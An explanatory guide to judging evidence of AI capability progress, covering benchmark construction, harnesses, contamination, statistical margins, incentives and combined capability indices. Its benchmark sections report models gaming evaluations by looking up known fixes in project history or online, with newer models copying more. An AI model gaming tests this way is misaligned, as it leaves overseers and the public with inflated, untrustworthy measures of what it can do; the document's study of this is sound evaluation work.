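# How to assess evidence of AI capability progress

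## What the dispute is about and how evidence bears on it

AI capability progress is the change over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Researchers track it using test scores, trials of AI systems on real work, and records from the companies that build them. Governments, investors and employers use the results, as do people on both sides of a larger dispute over whether AI systems will soon take over most of the work of building better AI systems. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and many who expect it also expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

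People on opposite sides often cite the same results. On 20 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, updated its measurements of how well AI models (the trained programs at the core of these systems) handle work relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast improvement that was becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes another part of the update, in which models had to design new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Optimists can accurately cite the growth, and sceptics can accurately cite the failed designs.

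### Five claims that people run together

Let X stand for some impressive feat, such as proving a famous theorem or writing a large program. Five claims then need separating:

- A system did X once.
- A system does X reliably.
- AI systems in general are improving at a certain rate.
- That rate is rising.
- Large consequences for the economy or for safety will follow soon.

An episode from November 2026 shows how quickly people move from the top of this list to the bottom. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude. Within days, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", and the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development. Common Dreams'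 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* took Wang to be reacting to the proof, which it described as unverified. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reported an independent verification in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

If the proof is sound, it shows that a mathematician and an AI system proved one great theorem. It doesn't show how many other problems people gave to Claude without result, or how much of the argument was Alpöge's own. Nobody can estimate a rate of improvement from one success, let alone a change in that rate. Wang also wrote that AI could soon "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", but most fields involve laboratories, patients or customers, and a theorem provides no information about those. He may have had better grounds from inside Meta, but the theorem alone is weak evidence for his claim.

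Measuring reliability requires repeated trials of each task, because an average score doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed this in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Suppose an AI agent, a system that acts on its own by running code or using other tools, scores 70% on a test. It might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a firm can safely assign it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which Narayanan called "pretty useless" for deployment. None of the agent tests that his team examined distinguished these cases.

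Long jobs make the problem worse. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because a chain of three such tasks succeeds only one time in eight. At 80% per task, the chain succeeds about half the time. Kirgis's judgment is too harsh when attempts are easy to check. If a computer can verify each attempt, as with a formal proof, four independent tries at 50% produce at least one success 94% of the time. The same success rate can therefore be very useful in mathematics and of little use in work that nobody checks.

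A fast rate is also easy to mistake for a rising one. A quantity that doubles every four months curves steeply upward on an ordinary chart, but its growth rate, in the sense used here, rises only if the doubling time shrinks. According to Williams, the length of software task that the best models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The main evidence for a further rise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's models had improved at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that someone who looked only at publicly released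 models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

### Terms for describing a result

Capability means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it usually does and what effect it has. The conditions matter a great deal. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that Google acknowledged halfway through the announcement that the prompt had grown to "many thousands of lines". Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Writing such a prompt is a form of elicitation, which is the effort people make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training.

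The agents in Google's run also had specialised roles and could delegate to one another, and another agent watched for cheating. These features are part of the harness, the software around a model that turns it into a system that can attempt a task (Rabanser and colleagues call it a scaffold). Engineers can get a better result by improving the harness alone, so a comparison of two models means little unless both had similar harnesses and elicitation.

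Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or working environment. Building a toy operating system is a common undergraduate exercise, and plenty of code for such systems is public. Google offered no analysis showing that its agents had not copied or memorized some of it. Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless counted the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck. Even that conclusion depends on Google's own account, because the prompt, code and logs are unpublished.

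A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability its users think it measures. A common example is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which scored high on the bar exam. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, repeats the objection that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. Employers can learn something about a human candidate from the exam because people who pass it tend to have other skills as well. An AI system that passes may lack those skills.

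A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a case from METR, where she works. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. METR's test suite contained so few tasks of that length that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

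### The main positions

All the leading positions allow that AI systems have improved a great deal. Their holders part company further down the list of claims.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, contrary to the usual complaint about hype. In early 2025 he had often guessed halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, takes a similar view. Todd cites its estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in that scenario, which predicted very fast progress. He had not expected large effects on output or employment by now,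 and he agrees that none have appeared.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, objects to inferring general ability from test scores. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to an essay in *Nature* which held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. They accuse such writers of "conflating increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself". They argue that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or closely similar data, and that the resulting systems do well under test conditions but degrade in only slightly different settings. They also describe a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold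 judgement while models gave confident answers. The economic studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025, so they are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. Their case against AGI having arrived is also compatible with very fast progress towards it.

Some of this dispute is about words. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton's belief that language models understand language as people do with Yann LeCun's remark that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, Hinton focuses on behaviour and LeCun on planning and reasoning, but both use the word "intelligence".

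In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam makes a complaint that no redefinition would settle, because it concerns quantities. He allows that the benchmark results may be correct as benchmark results, but argues from company data that they greatly overstate what AI accomplishes in real research. He calls the people whose charts he attacks "competent, smart, dedicated, honest", and asks everyone to stop "being AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists".

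Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor dispute the consequences. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They argue that better models have to become useful products, people have to adopt those products, and organisations then have to rebuild themselves around them. Factories took some 40 years to reorganise around electric power. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told his audience in 2026, but he added that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. That condition excludes the event the other side relies on, so he needs a separate argument about it. He argues that a program that tries out small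 changes to a model and keeps the ones that work would count as self-improving but would still be "glorified hyperparameter search", the automated tuning of settings. Even a far more inventive system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He rejects the idea that present systems are fancy auto-complete, and he grants that those who expect imminent superintelligence are right about the direction of events. He doubts the speed and scale they expect. He thinks self-improvement may come more slowly, superintelligence may be patchier and weaker, and society may change more gradually. He knows of no conclusive sceptical argument. Despite calling himself a sceptic, he predicted a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time when he talked to Yascha Mounk in *Dan Williams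 on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*.

The distinction between direction and speed also helps in assessing the other side's arguments. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point such systems will pass human intelligence. This is a persuasive argument about direction, but it includes no date for when that will happen.

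### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives a test for any piece of evidence in this dispute:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one view divided by the probability of a rival view, before the result comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. In the example here, the fast view is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, with large consequences soon after. The slow view is that capabilities will continue to improve, with consequences spread over decades. To keep the sums simple, suppose that one of these views must be right and that a reader gives the fast view a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The percentages that follow are invented for illustration.

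A company releases a model that sets a record on a coding benchmark. People who hold the fast view expected this, and so did Narayanan, whose account begins from rapidly improving models. If the record was 95% likely on either view, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the record, however impressive, doesn't help show which view is right.

Now suppose that outside researchers watch AI agents carry month-long research projects from idea to finished result, and that most of the projects succeed without human help. If this had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 on the fast view and a 15% chance on the slow one, the ratio is 4. The odds on the fast view rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the reader's probability rises from 20% to 50%. The absence of such a result would also be evidence. If 2027 ends without one, the ratio is 40% over 85%, a little under one half, and the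 reader's probability should fall to about 10%.

The same evidence can change people's minds by different amounts, depending on what they already believed. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves someone from 20% to 50%, but moves someone at 90% only to 97%. Reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic fit this pattern. Mowshowitz, who already expected fast progress, made minor updates and wondered why others were making major ones.

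The best-known general argument for scepticism also concerns prior odds. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," Williams writes, and a claim of the largest and fastest transformation in human history is extraordinary. Someone who starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, needs a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. One result with a ratio of 4 raises the probability to about 4%, and four such results raise it to about 72% if they are independent. But results often aren't independent. Four records on tests that share a flaw, or four statements from one company, may provide little more evidence than one.

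The principle is sound, but people sometimes use it to support more than it can. The low prior applies to imminent transformation. Rapid improvement in AI systems is no longer an extraordinary claim, because years of measurements support it. A sceptic may also apply the low prior only once. Someone who starts at 1% and then dismisses each new result because the conclusion still sounds incredible is counting the same doubt repeatedly. A low probability also doesn't settle what to do. Williams himself thinks the chance that the fast view is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

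### What incentives do to evidence

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from being believed. AI companies sell their models' capabilities and raise money by promising more capable ones. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic offered its shares to the public on 19 November 2026, which was two weeks after METR's assessment and in the same week as Alpöge's announcement. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* sets out the critics' complaint at length. They object that interviewers assume the people who build the technology must know best, and that even a warning of extinction advertises the product's power.

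Sceptics have audiences too. According to the speaker biography for his 2026 keynote, Narayanan's newsletter has over 75,000 readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called their essay "the most influential thing either of us had ever done"; they renamed the newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book. Naam and Williams ask their readers for paid subscriptions. Concern for reputation influences both sides, and its influence grows as exchanges become more heated. Alexander told Pinker that his public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and neither man can now concede much without embarrassment.

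If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement is about equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of a breakthrough should barely move. A reader who treats the company's incentive as a refutation mistakenly lowers the odds, when the announcement should at worst leave them unchanged. The incentive also doesn't affect evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, such as a computer-verified proof, which is equally good whoever publishes it and whatever their financial interest.

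Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. The pledge is good evidence that he is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. Anthropic's redactions are harder to assess. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but investors and critics then had to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust. Knowing that Anthropic had a motive does not settle how good the hidden evidence is, but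 letting more outsiders examine it would.

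## Scores on single benchmarks

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores. Outsiders can check these figures more easily than most company claims. But each score depends on choices made by several people, and some of those choices can change it by more than the gap between rival models.

### From a set of tasks to a published figure

A benchmark's scores depend partly on how its tasks were chosen. SWE-bench, the best-known family of coding benchmarks, uses bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A model gets the description of an issue and the code as it stood before programmers resolved the issue, and has to write its own solution, which is checked with hidden tests. Using public projects can raise scores, because a model may have seen the programmers' solutions in training. Vague task descriptions lower scores. Benchmark makers also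 tend to pick tasks that current models fail, so first scores on a new benchmark are low partly by design.

The developer or outside group running the test then chooses the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that switching harness changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Newer models can be less sensitive to the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in three harnesses each. The best and worst results differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

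A developer can raise its model's score by choosing a harness that suits the model. An outside group that runs every model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but some models may score below their best. Cognition, which sells coding agents, tried OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in three harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* gives 54.0% as the best result, slightly below the score OpenAI had reported.

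The evaluator also decides how many attempts to allow. Counting a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds turns a 30% success rate into 83%, while averaging the five leaves it near 30%.

More computing effort usually raises scores too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 74% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 82% at its highest in tests by Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Time limits can lower scores. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs hit the limit, although 65 of those still passed with the code written by then.

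Grading can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Dan and colleagues could pass a task under SWE-bench Pro's original grading without changing any project code, using a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". A score can also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or cut-off answers, which lower a score if the evaluator counts them as failures.

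Even so, Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, matched independent runs. Developers have few ways to favour their own models on a simple test, but they have more when they can vary the model itself. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's 2025 model Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks.

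### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a plateau in ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required an implementation detail the description never mentioned, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

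OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had deliberately chosen tasks that models failed. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best model had already scored 81%, so much of the apparent plateau was due to faulty tasks limiting the achievable score.

The audit also found contamination, which raises scores rather than lowering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and roughly identified the later software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized material. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of original repairs, and Gemini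 did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the answers. It doesn't show how many points they gained, because OpenAI published examples rather than a rate.

OpenAI told other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Most of the faults would cause correct work to fail, but some tests were so lax that incomplete repairs passed. Lax tests are one reason a model could score 80% when about 30% of the tasks were broken, and another is that some models had found the answers.

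Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, has since overhauled it with Reflection AI. In October 2026 Dan and colleagues published a version that repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Whenever they revised an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. They also blocked internet access during the test. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the weakest system they tried 87.2%. Every system had failed 18 of the tasks before the team rewrote the instructions. All the frontier systems solved 15 of those afterwards, so the earlier failures on those 15 were due to flaws in the test.

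The new scores also have weaknesses. Discarding tasks that models tended to fail would raise the average even if the models had not improved. The original repairs are older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training, and blocking internet access during the test doesn't rule that out.

### Answers that models looked up

A model can also find the answer during the test. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fix is often on the public web or in the project's version history. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the known fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, a result Cursor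 had no commercial reason to publish.

The drop for Opus 4.8 was much smaller than the amount of copying. If the lost points all came from copied answers, the model could still solve about three in four of the tasks where it had copied once copying was impossible. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a frontier model had passed 351 tasks by copying the repair, and that it still passed 237 of them, about two thirds, with the code-sharing site GitHub blocked. Copying therefore inflated the score, but the model could have solved most of the tasks where it copied by itself.

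The effect on the trend is more worrying, because newer models copied more. Cursor ran the following test on SWE-bench Multilingual, another test in the same family:

| Model (effort setting) | Leaks open | Leaks closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

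Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with the leaks open but by only 6 with them closed, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. Closing the leaks also moved Composer 2.5 from second place to last. Jain warns that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, because telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more copying.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report the same tendency more widely in the *International AI Safety Report*, with models exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than they did a year earlier. Checking a second benchmark can expose the problem. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The staff became suspicious and found that the model was getting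 the answers from the stored project history.

### FrontierMath and the end of a benchmark's useful life

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

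The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% isn't an exact measure of improvement. But the corrections can explain only a small part of it. Even if every correct answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58% in 2025, while the best model scored 5%.

A second doubt concerns access. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, that Epoch and OpenAI kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They conclude that the deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. The secrecy was a failure, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Testing on new problems from independent mathematicians could settle the matter better than assurances.

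Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of how a benchmark wears out. The power of a single task to separate strong models from one another is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the task and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c and falls as they move apart in either direction. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task has leaked or developers have trained for it. An evaluator can't tell which strong model is best from a task that they all solve or all fail. As c rises, the useful tasks become fewer and harder, and only experts, who are scarce, can write replacements.

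### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a system has to work out by acting in them. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

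OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web replied with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are real, but they measure different things. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and anyone comparing Astra with Opus 5 should use it. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's engineering around it. It is a fair measure of the product if customers get the same features and those features help with other long tasks, rather than mainly suiting this test.

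The harness accounts for the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores but can't explain the rise to 62.7%, twice the best result from six weeks earlier.

### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose model A solves 66 of 100 tasks and model B solves 60. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, another sample would have given slightly different scores. When the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

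√(0.66 × 0.34 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, or 13 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a 7-point lead for B to a 19-point lead for A. A six-point lead on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

Comparing the models task by task can do better. When both models take the same test, tasks that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is stronger. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of tasks that only A solves, c the number that only B solves and n the total. The standard error becomes

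√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 47 of the 100 tasks, and the formula would give the same 13-point margin as before. Real models tend to find the same tasks hard. If A solves 8 tasks that B fails, and B solves 2 that A fails, the scores are still 66 and 60, but the margin shrinks to about 6 points, which puts A's lead on the edge of being distinguishable from chance. Readers can't calculate this margin from the two totals alone, because the totals don't show how often the models disagree.

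In the harness study by Dan and colleagues, which tested three models in three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs, which is a good reason to run each task several times.

Scores on small tests have large margins of error. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, it could not distinguish that spread from chance. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 51 hardest tasks in the revised SWE-bench Pro, or 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. A sampling interval reflects only chance variation in the tasks and attempts, so it would be just as narrow if every answer had leaked.

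### Which scores reach the public

Finally, developers choose which results to publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements featured 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two companies' models will often find no test in common.

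Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agentic tasks, and xAI once used it to show "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues found that criticism of a benchmark's quality seemed to have little effect on its popularity. They also found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities.

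They conclude that developers use these benchmarks less as standard measurements than as flexible material for a story of progress. This is a fair description of announcements. Two equally good models would each score higher on about half of any 20 tests by chance, so each developer could publish a table of about ten wins. But the study left out the longer technical documents that companies publish with their models. Some of the variety in tests also exists because a company with a new speech or vision model needs tests that others don't. Selective reporting casts doubt on a claim that one model beats another, but less doubt on a rise over time on one test that outsiders run on every model.

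### Whether the gains carry over to new tests

If developers train models for the benchmarks, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue, scores should drop on each new test. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of its tasks, at a time when they solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. In a later account of *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best models solved under 45% of the public tasks and under 20% of the tasks from companies' private code. Models have since scored far above 45% on the public tasks. The models may have done better on the public tasks because they were familiar with public code, or because the private tasks were harder.

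Optimists answer that scores also rise on tests whose contents developers can't see. ARC Prize kept the tasks behind its ARC-AGI-3 scores private, and those scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Most FrontierMath problems are also unpublished. Memorised answers can't explain much of this progress, and Opus 4.8 still beat Opus 4.6 by 6 points after Cursor had closed the leaks. These results don't fit the sceptics' strongest claim, that the gains are mostly an illusion.

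Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems, even if the test questions stay hidden. This produces real skill, but perhaps only at problems of that kind. The first score on a new test, before anyone can prepare for it, is better evidence of general ability. Even then, an evaluator should compare successive models on the test, because any one score depends partly on how difficult its makers chose to make it.

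### Two tests made from paid work

Tests based on paid work should show whether skill carries over to ordinary jobs, but the two best-known ones gave opposite impressions when they appeared in autumn 2025. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own occupations, and expert graders compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, made by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, agents attempted whole freelance projects, including animation, architecture and product design. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of them. The systems tested are now a year old, but the reasons for the gap still matter for reading newer scores.

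GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours on average and came with the instructions and files needed. The freelance projects took nearly 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and many required several kinds of file to work together. The two were also scored differently, so a model can win half of its comparisons on short, well-described tasks and still fail almost every long project, because a client can reject a whole delivery over one unusable file. OpenAI (2026) argues that GDPval has an advantage over SWE-bench because OpenAI's experts write its tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result. This makes leaks and over-strict tests less likely, but it doesn't make a seven-hour assignment representative of a job.

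## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. The language models of the 2010s would all score zero on FrontierMath, though some were much better than others. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Neither test can show how much AI systems improved between the 2010s models and these later ones. Averaging each model's scores across benchmarks doesn't solve this, because a model that wasn't tested on the hard benchmarks would get a higher average.

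*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the project. Epoch uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks.

### Joining tests through shared models

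The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and links them with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% and flattens out at both ends. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult, so a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them. A benchmark with a shallow slope mixes easy and hard tasks, so it stays useful for longer.

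Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. A's two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, and the models' scores on the hard test show how far B is ahead of A. If the two tests have equal slopes, B should score about 97% on the easy test.

Exam boards use a close relative of this method, item response theory, to compare pupils who took different tests. It normally uses answers to single questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. From 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduced the scores with the smallest squared errors. They did not use release dates or computing power in the estimates, yet the estimated capabilities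 of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. The index also predicts METR's task-length results fairly well.

The equation doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose two fixed points. Epoch AI did this for the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-5 is therefore 20 points ahead by definition, and it makes no sense to call it 15% more capable.

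### What a point on the index means

Rearranging the equation shows what equal steps in capability amount to. If p is the score, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

The left side is the log-odds of success. On any one benchmark, equal gains in capability produce equal changes in log-odds, but not equal changes in percentage points:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
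| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is barely visible on an ordinary chart, but in log-odds it is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and larger than one from 50% to 60%. If a model improves steadily in log-odds, its score on a hard test will therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. On a test with 50 problems, though, going from 2% to 4% means solving one more problem, which could easily be luck.

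Log-odds remove one distortion, but critics of such charts object that index points have no natural unit either. The spacing between models depends on which tasks the benchmark makers happened to write and on the decision to use a logistic curve. For example, if the best models of three successive years have index values of 110, 120 and 140, the second gain is twice the first. Subtracting 100 from each value, dividing by 10 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1 and 2, so the two gains become equal. The new values keep the models in the same order and, with a suitably reshaped curve, would predict every benchmark score exactly as well as the old ones.

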